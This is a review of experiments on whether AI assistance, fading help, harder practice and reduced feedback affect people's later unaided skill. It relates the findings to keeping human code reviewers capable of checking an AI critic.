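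Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people would give up sooner. After watching an AI finish tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels like more effort than before. They would then hand over more work, which would shift their expectations further. They may also never find out what they can do alone, and so have little reason to believe that persisting will help. The experiments did not test either idea, and annoyance at losing the AI could explain some of the skipping. The control group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but it held only worked examples they had already seen, so they lost much less help than the people who lost an AI that could answer every question.

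This is weak experimental evidence that the Polish endoscopists, if AI affected them at all, tried less hard but kept their skill. Doctors have far more reason to keep trying than people paid a flat fee of about three dollars. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect may wear off within hours.

### Making help cost something

If easy access to help is the problem, deducting points for using it might protect learning. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, and analysed results from 124 American graduates. Each puzzle had six objects and five clues that fixed their order. People solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. The simulated AI was always right, and each request revealed the position of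 one randomly chosen object. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap, 6.7 times on average against 3.3. Wu and colleagues measured skill by the number of objects placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, this rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 where help was expensive and 1.32 where it was cheap. This order fits the idea that help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests, and the difference in learning between cheap help and none, were significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. By the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI.

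When people asked seems to have mattered more than how often. Wu and colleagues estimated each person's underlying ability from their speed and accuracy, before and after the AI phase. They modelled the change in ability $\delta_i$ of person $i$ as

$$\delta_i = \alpha_0 + \alpha_\theta\,\theta_i + \alpha_{\text{solo}}\,\text{Solo}_i + \text{noise},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's initial ability and $\text{Solo}_i$ is the average share of the time on each puzzle that they spent working before asking for help. Someone who never asked gets a share of 100%. The estimate of $\alpha_{\text{solo}}$ was 0.125, with a 95% credible interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so people who worked alone for longer gained more. When Wu and colleagues used the number of requests instead, its coefficient was almost exactly zero. The interval only just excludes zero, though, and people chose for themselves when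 to ask. Those who enjoy puzzles may both hold out longer and improve faster.

Giving people less help per request is not obviously safer. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of puzzle, reported in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied how many of the six positions each request revealed. People who could see three did better while they had the help and, on average, no worse afterwards. People who could see only one got no benefit at the time and later did somewhat worse than those without AI (p = 0.08). Unlike a teacher's hint about the next step, one revealed position gives away a small part of the answer without showing how to work out the rest.

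The average for the three-position help also combines different results for strong and weak starters. People who had started strong ended at 5.2 correct objects per minute and people who had started weak at 2.6, a wider gap than without AI (4.8 and 3.4). The weak starters had asked for help earlier and more often than the strong ones.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. 61% said they had mainly wanted answers, 27% had wanted hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. The answer-seekers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for the hint-seekers and 77% for the control group, and they also skipped the most. All the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for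 answers rather than hints caused the difference.

The people who were offered the AI but ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, even though both groups had practised without AI. Unless that difference is chance (there were only 37 of them), it mostly reflects what sort of people they were. People who turn down an easy answer are probably more diligent, or better at fractions, than three easy pretest problems can reveal. Such differences between people could also explain the equally large gap between the control group and the answer-seekers. The randomisation does establish the average loss of 6 points across everyone who was offered the AI.

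Matching people on their starting ability doesn't fully solve this problem, because two people with the same starting score can still differ in how much they care about improving. In the earlier puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues matched people who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles with non-users who had started out equally good. The heavy users later placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, against 5.0 for the matched non-users, and took almost 50% longer. Lighter users did no worse than the non-users they were matched with.

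The Turkish trial avoids the difficulty because the researchers decided which classes could get answers. Many of the students with GPT Tutor would presumably have copied answers if they could, as the GPT Base students did. The trial is therefore the best evidence that withholding answers prevents the harm. It also suggests changing the tool, since students left to themselves mostly asked for the answer. But changing the tool only works if people can't get answers elsewhere. Staff in the Turkish classrooms stopped students from opening other websites, while most people at home or at work can open an unrestricted chatbot in another tab. For this reason, Liu and colleagues expect AI tutors that only ask guiding questions to help "at the margins".

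### When AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students benefited on average from an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI, and nearly all returned about a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

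The students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on the first test, when the others averaged 56.3%, and 5.1 points higher a week later, when the others averaged 49.5%. Both gains are about 0.27 standard deviations. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also clearer and more relevant to the question, though the improvement in overall quality could have been due to chance. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most about a third of the group's gain on that test.

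The task is probably one reason for the different result. These students were reading up on a topic, and they used ChatGPT most often to explain concepts. The Turkish students and the programmers were meant to learn by solving problems, which an AI can do for them. Time also matters. The Middlebury students had little else to do in the laboratory, so those with AI spent as long on the topic as those without, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that people who use AI to finish early may not see the same gains.

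From the chat logs, the researchers classified 49% of the AI users as working with the AI and 32% as having it do the work for them. Students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays than the control group while they had AI (by 0.54 standard deviations), but no better a week later (0.02). The difference between the two kinds of user was less clear in the test scores. A week later, the estimated gain was 0.29 standard deviations for those who had worked with the AI and 0.19 for those who had let it do the work, and neither estimate is statistically reliable. Students again chose how to use the AI, so these two groups were not randomly assigned.

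A study with a longer delay found a worse result for AI users. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. According to PsyPost, 85 students took the test, and the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the traditional group. Because 29% of the students missed the test, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

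Contractor and Reyes also collected estimates from 13 other randomised experiments that tested people without AI, and the average gain was 0.18 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that AI generally harms learning, but their collection leaves out the studies by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues, and it mixes plain chatbots with specially designed tutors. They note that the losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from settings where it acted as a coach. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, likewise got their most encouraging results by building AI tutoring into maths practice that aimed at three correct answers in a row, though the gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant.

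### Beginners, and experts with something new to learn

Most people in these trials were learning something new, and they used the AI for between a few minutes and a few classroom sessions. The results therefore bear mainly on never-skilling. They cannot show that a skill built up over twenty years would wear away, because testing that would require people who already have the skill to go a long time without using it.

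The fraction experiments are a partial exception, since most adults learned fractions at school. But fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have made them forget. The control group had just practised more and was perhaps more willing to persist, so the result is some evidence about rustiness and effort but very little about skill decay.

None of the trials tested whether people could catch an AI's mistakes, which is what an overseer does. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest. On those questions, people who had encountered fewer errors while learning were much less able to find them later. If that gap holds up in bigger samples, it would be bad news for code review.

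Never-skilling can affect experts too. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience, including among programmers with seven years or more, because the library was new to all of them. An engineer who reviews code is a beginner again whenever the company adopts an unfamiliar framework. If AI does most of the work in the first months, the engineer may never learn the framework well enough to review that code alone, and testing how well they review older code would not reveal this.

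## Do learners do better when a tutoring system's help fades?

Fading helps some learners, but not reliably. The most encouraging results come from software that removes more help only after the learner gets something right, but those trials were small. Removing help at a fixed pace has had mixed results. In the largest review of the field, programs worked about as well whether or not their help changed.

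In the trials of AI assistants, people had help throughout practice and then lost all of it at once. With fading, the help shrinks during practice, so learners are already working alone before the test. Educational psychologists have studied fading closely since about 2000, mostly with software that teaches mathematics or basic engineering. Researchers in motor learning have tried something similar with feedback.

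Fading is one part of scaffolding, which is support that lets a learner do something they can't yet do alone. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in a 1976 paper, *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*, about a tutor helping young children build a wooden pyramid. Belland (2017) notes in *Instructional Scaffolding* that the idea did not originally rest on any theory of learning. Researchers later tied it to several theories, which led them to strategies that remove help over time, add it, or do both.

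### Fading a worked example

Most experiments on fading use worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions. Beginners given a problem without its solution spend much of their attention comparing what they have with the goal and looking for a way to reach it, and they may find the answer without learning much about the method. A worked example spares them that search, but they still have to learn to solve problems themselves.

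Fading is a way to get from one to the other. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006), in *Comparing Static Fading with Adaptive Fading to Independent Problem Solving*, taught high-school students to find the total resistance of electrical circuits. In one of their problems, a 6-volt battery powers two speakers wired in parallel, with resistances of 16 and 8 ohms. The solution has three steps:

1. Divide the voltage by each resistance to get the current through each speaker: $6/16 = 0.375$ and $6/8 = 0.75$ amps.
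2. Add the currents: $0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125$ amps.
3. Divide the voltage by the total current: $6/1.125 \approx 5.3$ ohms.

With backward fading, the learner first sees a problem with all three steps filled in. Later problems leave the last step blank, then the last two, and finally all three. Forward fading starts by leaving the first step blank. After each attempt, the software confirms the answer if it is right and shows the correct one if it is wrong.

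An alternative to fading is to pair each complete example with a complete problem. In earlier experiments on probability, students learned more from backward fading than from such pairs. Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, expected the same result with circuits but did not find it.

In one experiment, 185 students on introductory engineering courses were randomly assigned to practise with fading help or with pairs of an example and a problem, with either the example or the problem first. All the students had 12 steps to solve themselves. On test problems like the ones they had practised, the three groups averaged between 11.3 and 11.4 out of 12, which left almost no room for one method to beat another. On harder problems that required the same principles in a different order, the fading group averaged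 5.9 out of 12, compared with 7.3 for the example-first group and 7.0 for the problem-first group. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest any advantage for fading. Among the students who knew least at the start, the fading group averaged 3.7 and the example-first group 5.6.

Students who switched between full help and none learned about as much as students whose help shrank in stages. This is mildly encouraging for intermittent withdrawal, which follows a similar pattern. But the students were learning something new, and the exercise took only about 17 minutes.

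### How quickly should the help go?

Reisslein and colleagues suspected that removing help from one more step with every problem had been too fast for beginners. In a follow-up, *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning*, Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein (2007) tested different speeds on 235 engineering freshmen. They sorted the students by pretest score, then randomly assigned those at each level to one of three schedules. Slow fading blanked out one more step every two problems, and fast fading blanked out one more every problem. The third group read an introduction, then went straight to complete problems. All three groups again had 12 steps to solve themselves.

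The table gives average scores, out of 19, on test problems like the ones the students had practised.

| Knowledge at the start | Slow fading | Fast fading | Straight to problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (58 students) | 17.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| High (66 students) | 16.9 | 18.9 | 18.6 |

Beginners did much better with slow fading than with fast fading, which helped them no more than practicing without worked examples. The students who already knew a lot did worst with slow fading. The schedule made no significant difference for the 111 students in between, or on average across all students. A company that tried one schedule on a mixed group of reviewers might conclude that the speed of fading doesn't matter, even though it matters a good deal for the newest and most experienced reviewers.

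Guidance that helps a novice stops helping as they learn more, and can eventually get in the way. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that people who already know the method still have to read the steps and fit them to their own way of working, which uses up attention they could spend on the problem. The effect can also appear in the same people over time. Reisslein and colleagues cite a study by Kalyuga and colleagues of trade apprentices learning to program relay circuits. At first the apprentices learned more from examples than from solving problems, but this advantage disappeared as their training went on.

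The beginners in the freshman trial may have benefited from seeing more worked steps, regardless of how quickly these were removed. The slow group saw 12, the fast group six and the third group none. The effect was also clear only on familiar kinds of problem. On problems that required students to apply the principles in a new order, the data did not show that the best schedule depended on what students already knew. Each figure in the table is based on roughly 20 students, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

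Practice scores did not differ significantly between the schedules, so an instructor who watched only the practice would have had no reason to change the pace. Most students on the wrong schedule didn't notice that the pace was wrong for them. Of the beginners who went straight to problems, 42% thought the pace was too fast, and 22% of the advanced students on slow fading thought it was too slow.

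### Waiting for a correct step

A fixed schedule moves on whether or not the learner has kept up. In their high-school trial, Reisslein and colleagues compared one with adaptive fading, in which the amount of help depends on the student's last answers. Their 65 students had no previous knowledge of circuits. About half of them got the same slow schedule that later suited the beginners among the freshmen. The others got one full example, then a problem with the last step blank. After that, if $m$ was the number of blank steps in the current problem, the number in the next one was

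$$
m_{\text{next}} =
\begin{cases}
\min(m+1,\ 3) & \text{if the student solved all } m \text{ steps},\\
3-k & \text{if the student got step } k \text{ wrong}.
\end{cases}
$$

A student who solved the last step had to solve the last two on the next problem. If the student then got the second step wrong, the following problem had the first two steps filled in and left only the third to solve. This is a simple form of contingent support, in which help increases after a person fails and decreases after they succeed. Both groups had at most 20 minutes to work through up to eight problems.

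On familiar problems, students with adaptive fading averaged 94.9%, compared with 86.8% for those on the fixed schedule. The whole difference came from students with lower school grades, who scored 94.6% with adaptive fading and 77.1% without it. Students with higher grades scored about 95% either way, and may have had no room to improve. The adaptive group did better despite seeing fewer worked steps, 9.6 on average compared with 12, and practising for almost two minutes less.

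Adaptive fading nearly tripled the average score on problems that required the same principles in a new order, but only from 6.9% to 20.2%. Most students in both groups evidently couldn't do these problems. They had learned a three-step procedure but still had trouble when the question gave them a current instead of the battery's voltage. This limitation would be serious for a code reviewer, because the most important faults may be of a kind the training didn't include.

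It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting the help to students' mistakes. The adaptive schedule began removing help one problem earlier, and good students could get through it much faster, so the two groups also differed in pace. A cleaner experiment would put students in pairs and use one student's answers to set the schedule for both. If the students whose answers set the schedule still learned more, the difference would have to come from adapting the help to their mistakes.

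### Six experiments with a geometry tutor

The students on the fixed schedule in that trial could not ask a tutor for hints. *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* (Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues, 2011) describes a harder test of adaptive fading, a laboratory experiment by Ron Salden and colleagues. The experiment used the Cognitive Tutor, a program that gives students problems suited to their level, checks each step, offers hints and keeps a running estimate of which principles each student has mastered.

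The 57 German students, 19 in each group, worked through 15 geometry problems. For every step they had to name the principle that justified it. If two angles add up to 90 degrees and one is 60, for instance, the answer is 30 and the reason is "complementary angles". One group had to supply all the answers and reasons, with the tutor's normal feedback and hints. For the other two groups, the tutor at first filled in the answers and the students supplied only the reasons. It then stopped filling in answers, on a fixed schedule for one group and, for the other, once a student's explanations showed that they understood the principle.

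The adaptive group did better than the other two groups combined, both immediately ($d = 0.49$) and a week later ($d = 0.59$). These are moderate effects ($d$ is the difference between the average scores in standard deviations). The delayed result is valuable because most experiments on fading test people only at the end of the session. However, because the comparison combines the other two groups, we can't tell from it whether adaptive fading beat fixed fading. Salden and colleagues also found a trend across the three groups, with adaptive fading first and ordinary tutoring last, but such a trend can come mostly from the difference between those two groups.

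The effects are also imprecise. The standard error of $d$ for groups of size $n_1$ and $n_2$ is roughly

$$
\mathrm{SE}(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}}.
$$

With 19 students in one group and 38 in the other, the 95% interval for the immediate effect runs from about −0.1 to 1.0, so the true effect could be very large or zero. The published immediate result is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test.

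Shortly before the laboratory experiment, Salden and colleagues made the same comparison in geometry classes in Pennsylvania. Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues list the project's experiments in *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* and report that students with adaptive fading did better on a delayed test than students with ordinary tutoring ($d = 0.96$). This effect appears much larger than the one in the laboratory, but the estimate is imprecise. Although 51 students took part, the reported statistics imply that this comparison included only 22 of them, and the same formula gives an interval from about 0.1 to 1.8. The two positive results make it more likely that adaptive fading has some benefit, but the size of that benefit remains uncertain.

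The positive results also look less impressive beside the rest of the project. Renkl and colleagues compared faded examples with ordinary tutoring in six of the project's experiments.

| Experiment | Students | Type of fading | Effect on test scores, compared with ordinary tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Germany | 50 | Fixed | None, but students finished sooner |
| Laboratory, Germany | 30 | Fixed | Better on conceptual questions only, and students finished sooner |
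| Laboratory, US | 45 | Fixed | None |
| Classroom, US | 51 | Fixed and adaptive | Adaptive fading better on the delayed test |
| Laboratory, Germany | 57 | Fixed and adaptive | Adaptive fading better than the other two groups combined, on both tests |
| Laboratory, US | 62 | Fixed | None |

Three of the six experiments found no overall difference in what students learned. Both experiments that included adaptive fading found a benefit, but none of the four with only a fixed schedule found one across the whole test. This difference is the best reason to think that adapting the schedule matters.

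Part of the reason is that ordinary tutoring already helps a lot. Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues wrote *The worked-example effect: Not an artefact of lousy control conditions* to answer critics who had argued that worked examples look effective only when the comparison group gets no support. In the first of its two experiments, adding faded examples to the Cognitive Tutor saved time, but students learned about as much as they did without the examples.

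Weitz, Salden and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving*, found the same pattern with college students learning statistics. Mixing unfaded worked examples into tutored practice made no significant difference to their scores but cut the time they needed for calculation problems from 26 minutes to 18. Saving that time could be useful to a company training reviewers, but it would not improve their judgment.

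The geometry experiment also suggests how to tell whether someone is ready for less help. Otieno and colleagues found that students who often gave wrong reasons during practice did worse on a test a week later, on problems unlike those they had practised, with a correlation of −0.49. For wrong answers the correlation was only −0.12. The comparison is slightly biased against answers, because the tutor had filled in many of them for two of the three groups, which left fewer to count. But someone can plausibly get an answer right by imitation without knowing why it is right. An engineer whose critic fades might likewise agree with it on every change for bad reasons, and a schedule based only on the engineer's verdicts would then withdraw the help too soon.

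### Does the help need to fade at all?

Most of these experiments compare one way of introducing unaided practice with another. To test whether help has to fade, researchers must compare fading help with help that stays. In one such experiment, the geometry project assigned 151 students to ordinary tutoring, adaptive fading, or worked answers on all the required problems, and gave them nine to ten hours, about twice as long as in its earlier classroom experiments. Renkl and colleagues list the experiment as still in progress and report no results.

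*Does working memory moderate the effect of fading on math performance?* describes a smaller comparison, in which 114 sixth-graders did three days of geometry homework with faded examples, faded examples plus prompts to explain them, complete examples plus the same prompts, or problems only. The faded examples without prompts produced the largest gains. The pupils also did the tests as homework, so they may not have worked alone. As with the engineering freshmen, the effect of fading depended on how much the pupils already knew.

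In the most relevant trial for working adults, Kissane, Sweller and colleagues (2008) taught employees of a financial services company in a classroom, using faded examples, pairs of examples and problems, or problems alone (*The consequences of fading instructional guidance on delayed performance*). Fading produced the best results throughout, and its advantage was statistically significant on the delayed test and on new kinds of problem. This contradicts the circuit trial, in which fading was no better than alternating. If the difference is real, it may be because the circuit trial tested students immediately and missed a benefit that appeared only later. The result also makes it less likely that fading works only for schoolchildren. But the employees were learning something new, and the trial did not test whether fading helped them keep expertise they already had.

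Brian Belland and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Most of this scaffolding is less prescriptive than a worked example and supports students while they work out their own solutions to complex, open-ended problems. These problems are closer to an overseer's work than circuit problems with one correct answer are.

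Belland, Walker and colleagues' conclusions about fading changed as they added studies. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (2014), which covered 35 studies, found that help that adapted to students' performance had larger effects than help that faded on a fixed schedule. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2015) found that help with no fading had larger effects than help with fixed fading. Whether the help faded accounted for 30% of the variation in results, and the researchers advised designers to avoid fixed schedules.

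The full analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), covered 144 experimental studies. Scaffolding improved results by 0.46 standard deviations on average, and the size of the effect did not depend on whether the help changed over time or on the rule used to change it. This null result for fading deserves more weight than the two earlier analyses because it draws on far more evidence. If withdrawing help were important for learning in general, programs that withdrew it should have shown larger effects.

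Programs that fade their help might still have been more effective than they appeared in the analysis. It compares separate studies, so the effect of fading is mixed up with the studies' other differences. For example, the programs that fade may have taught harder subjects or faced stronger comparison groups. A trial that randomly assigned students to fading or constant help, as the unfinished geometry experiment did, would be much better evidence.

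The type of help matters too. Students who are prompted to plan an experiment or justify a claim still do the thinking themselves, so leaving the prompts in place doesn't reduce their practice. Similarly, full answers harmed the Turkish students' exam results, but hints did not. An AI critic that lists the faults in code does the searching for the reviewer, so constant help of that kind could do harm even if constant prompts do none.

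### What a geometry tutor knows that an AI critic may not

All of these tutoring systems contain the correct answers, so the software can mark each step, show learners their mistakes and decide when to remove more help. Real code may not come with a correct answer. If the engineer approves a change that the critic objected to, the engineer may have missed a bug, or the critic may have raised a false alarm. An adaptive schedule that treats the critic's opinion as correct would reward the engineer for agreeing with it, and give more help to a reviewer who was right to disagree. Language-model tutors that fade their help have the same problem wherever nobody can check the model's answer.

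A company could get around this in training by using old changes whose bugs have since been found, or by planting bugs in code. The engineer would practise on problems with known answers, as the geometry students did. This should work best for familiar kinds of fault. Even with adaptive fading, the high-school students scored only 20% when the problem changed form, so practice on known bugs may not help engineers much with faults that nobody has seen before.

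Help with code review is also hard to fade step by step. A student who sees two lines of a solution and a blank knows that something is missing and where it goes. If the critic lists only two of the four faults in a change, the engineer may reasonably think the list is complete. The software could say that two more faults remain, but that would tell the engineer something a reviewer working alone wouldn't know. The last stage of training would have to drop that message too, and include some changes with no faults.

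The expertise reversal effect suggests that experienced reviewers should not have to sit through the same faded examples as new ones. It does not suggest that AI help damages the skill of experienced overseers. The advanced freshmen on slow fading learned less from a 15-minute lesson than they could have, but there is no sign that they lost anything they knew before it.

For experienced overseers, the larger difference is the purpose of the help. A geometry student starts without the skill and needs the tutor only until they can solve the problems alone. The engineer could already review code before the critic was introduced. The company will probably keep using the critic for as long as it catches bugs, so the engineer's skill has to last through years of nearly constant help. None of these trials followed anyone for that long, and none tested whether occasional practice without help keeps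 people good at a task they had already mastered when they have constant help the rest of the time.

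## Does harder practice improve later unaided performance?

Some kinds of harder practice improve later unaided performance. People usually remember more later if they practise by recalling material instead of rereading it, or if they spread their practice out. Mixing different tasks often helps too. The evidence is much weaker for giving learners less feedback, the method that most resembles fading.

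Psychologists call these methods desirable difficulties, a term Robert Bjork introduced in 1994 for conditions that slow people down during practice but improve what they can do afterwards. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, explain the effect with two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something now, and it depends on how recently they encountered it and on the cues around them. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is tied to other things they know, and it slows forgetting. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength, but practice builds more storage strength when retrieval strength has dropped, so a little forgetting makes the next session more useful.

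With an AI critic, the engineer could easily misjudge their own ability. A fault looks obvious once the critic has pointed to it, so the engineer may think they would have found it alone. The Bjorks warn about this kind of mistake, in which people overrate their ability because something comes to mind easily with cues that will be missing later.

### Recalling instead of rereading

In the second of two experiments in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 180 students spent four periods on a short passage about the sun or sea otters, either reading it or writing down all they could remember. Half took a final recall test five minutes later, and the other half a week later.

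| What students did in the four periods | Average times they read the passage | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read the passage remembered the most after five minutes and the least after a week. They were also the most confident that they would remember it. Nobody told the students what they had left out or got wrong. A single attempt at recall gave most of the benefit, and the difference between one attempt and three could be due to chance.

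The recall periods lasted ten minutes and the reading periods only five, so the students who did more recall also spent longer on the passage. The extra time can't fully explain the benefit of recall, because both kinds of period lasted seven minutes in the first experiment, and after a week students remembered 56% of a passage they had recalled once, compared with 42% of one they had read twice.

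In *Reflections on the Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect*, Roediger and Karpicke (2017) explain that they chose rereading for comparison because students usually study that way. Their result therefore shows that recall beats rereading, which is common but passive. It is less clear how recall would compare with checking each fault on a critic's list against the code.

Most of the trials of AI assistants tested people within minutes of practice, when rereading still appears to work better than recall. If getting answers from an AI works like rereading, those trials may have understated the harm. But the Middlebury students who read up on a topic with ChatGPT kept their advantage for a week.

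The Bjorks describe a closely related result, the generation effect, in which people learn more from producing an answer than from being shown it. This is good support for delayed assistance, which makes the engineer search for the faults without taking the critic away.

### Spreading practice out and mixing it up

*New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes a 1978 experiment in which Landauer and Bjork showed people made-up names once each and then tested them three times on each name. When the three tests came back to back, people got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. With four or five other items between tests, they got about 43% right during practice and 41% later. People remembered the most later, 48%, when the first test came almost at once and the gaps between tests then grew longer.

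The Bjorks consider the benefit of spacing out practice one of the most general and robust effects in research on learning, but people don't necessarily like practicing that way. Schmidt and Bjork mention a study of keyboard training in which trainees learned least from the schedules they liked best. If a company let reviewers choose their own practice schedules, they might also choose ones that they learn less from.

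Interleaving means switching between tasks during practice instead of finishing one before starting the next. Rohrer and Taylor taught students formulas for the volumes of different solids, either one at a time or mixed together. A week later, students who had done the mixed practice solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for the others.

For movement skills, the benefit of interleaving is less certain. In 1979 Shea and Morgan had people learn three patterns for knocking down small barriers, with 18 attempts at each. Those who practised the patterns in random order improved more slowly but did much better ten days later on a test that also mixed the patterns. When researchers later pooled many such studies, they found that interleaving improved retention in the laboratory but had almost no effect in applied settings. Researchers still disagree about how to analyse the data.

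Studies of spacing and interleaving vary when people practise and in what order, but not how much help they get. They therefore can't show that an engineer needs unaided reviews, but their results suggest that a company using such reviews should spread them over several weeks and include different kinds of fault.

### Feedback as a crutch

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in a 1984 review of research on how people learn movements. According to the hypothesis, feedback after every attempt guides people towards the right movement, so they do well in practice. But they may come to depend on the feedback and never learn to judge their own attempts, in which case they will do badly once it stops.

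The US Army funded some of the early tests because soldiers learn to shoot with clear feedback but may have to fight in smoke or poor light, where they can't tell whether they hit the target. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, asked 72 students to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly one second. Each student made 140 attempts. Some saw a graph of their time after every attempt. Others saw a graph only after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts, with their times for the whole set.

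During practice, students did worse the longer they waited for the graph. Their average error was 22 milliseconds with immediate feedback and 52 with feedback every 15 attempts. The groups did about equally well on a test without feedback ten minutes later. Two days later the order had reversed, and the students who had waited 15 attempts for feedback made errors about half as large as those who had got it after every attempt.

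In another experiment, Schmidt and Shapiro gave some students feedback after every attempt and others after every third. The two groups did not differ reliably on tests ten minutes or two days later. Schmidt and Shapiro nonetheless wrote in their summary that less frequent feedback "results in superior retention".

Winstein and Schmidt tested fading directly in 1990. According to Schmidt and Bjork, one group got feedback after every attempt. The other got it every time at first and then less and less often, for half of the attempts overall. Both groups did about equally well during practice, but the faded group did better on later tests, and its lead was larger after two days than after ten minutes.

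Harder practice can lead to better test performance even when the test resembles the easier practice. In one version of the fading experiment, everyone got feedback after every attempt on the final test, and the faded group still did better. Similarly, children who had practised throwing beanbags at targets two and four feet away were more accurate at three feet than children who had practised only at three feet. Schmidt and Bjork used such experiments to answer the objection that practice without feedback helps only because it resembles a test without feedback. Bjork (2018) recalls that William Estes, the editor of the journal that published their 1992 paper, raised a similar objection. Schmidt and Bjork concluded that practice has to exercise the same mental processes as the test, even if the conditions look different.

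Detecting errors may be one of those processes. Schmidt and Bjork suggest that people who always get feedback pay less attention to their own movements and so become worse at noticing mistakes, which would be a serious problem for an overseer. They also cite Schooler and Anderson's study of people learning the programming language LISP, in which less frequent feedback made performance worse during practice but improved retention.

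### The pooled evidence on feedback

The guidance hypothesis has not held up well in meta-analyses. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer combined 40 studies in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning*. They found that reduced feedback had a small advantage of 0.22 standard deviations on tests at least a day after practice. The advantage appeared in laboratory tasks but not in sports, and mainly after a lot of practice.

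Selective reporting may account for some of the apparent benefit of reduced feedback. Marschall and colleagues could include 25 results from later tests, and 15 of them favoured reduced feedback. They had to leave out another 23 because the papers gave too few statistics, and only four of those favoured it.

McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) analysed more data in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, with 75 comparisons from 61 papers and 2,228 people. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback at any time point, from practice through to delayed tests. They also estimated that the studies had far too few participants to detect a realistic effect.

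*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* reports a preregistered analysis. Most of the 74 eligible articles lacked the necessary data, so the analysis covers 37 studies with 1,145 people. Reduced feedback improved performance by 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The hypothesis predicts a larger benefit on delayed tests, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

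To see how small these experiments were, suppose that the true effect is $d = 0.21$. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, an experiment that compares two equal groups needs about

$$
n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx 356
$$

people in each group. The studies in the preregistered analysis had an average of 31 people in total. Split into two groups, that gives about a 9% chance of detecting the effect. An experiment of that size also reaches significance only if the observed difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, more than three times the assumed effect. The striking early results may therefore be exaggerated even if the hypothesis is right.

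Individual experiments support very different feedback schedules. In a balance task in *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people who got feedback on 67% of attempts improved, but those who got it on 33% or 100% did not. Two experiments on more complicated movements favoured frequent feedback. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) used a ski simulator in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, and in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) taught 20 people to coordinate their arm joints in a new way. Reducing feedback may be a poor idea when the task is already hard, as an overseer's often is.

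Even if reducing feedback helps, the reduction may not need to be gradual. Chen's *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)* compared fading feedback with spreading it evenly through practice on a timing task. Later performance was best after practice with feedback on 30% of attempts, spread evenly.

Finding that feedback frequency has little or no effect would still be useful. Marschall and colleagues point out that instructors need not comment on every attempt, since learners seem to lose little when feedback is less frequent. Trainee reviewers likewise might not need a marked answer for every practice change.

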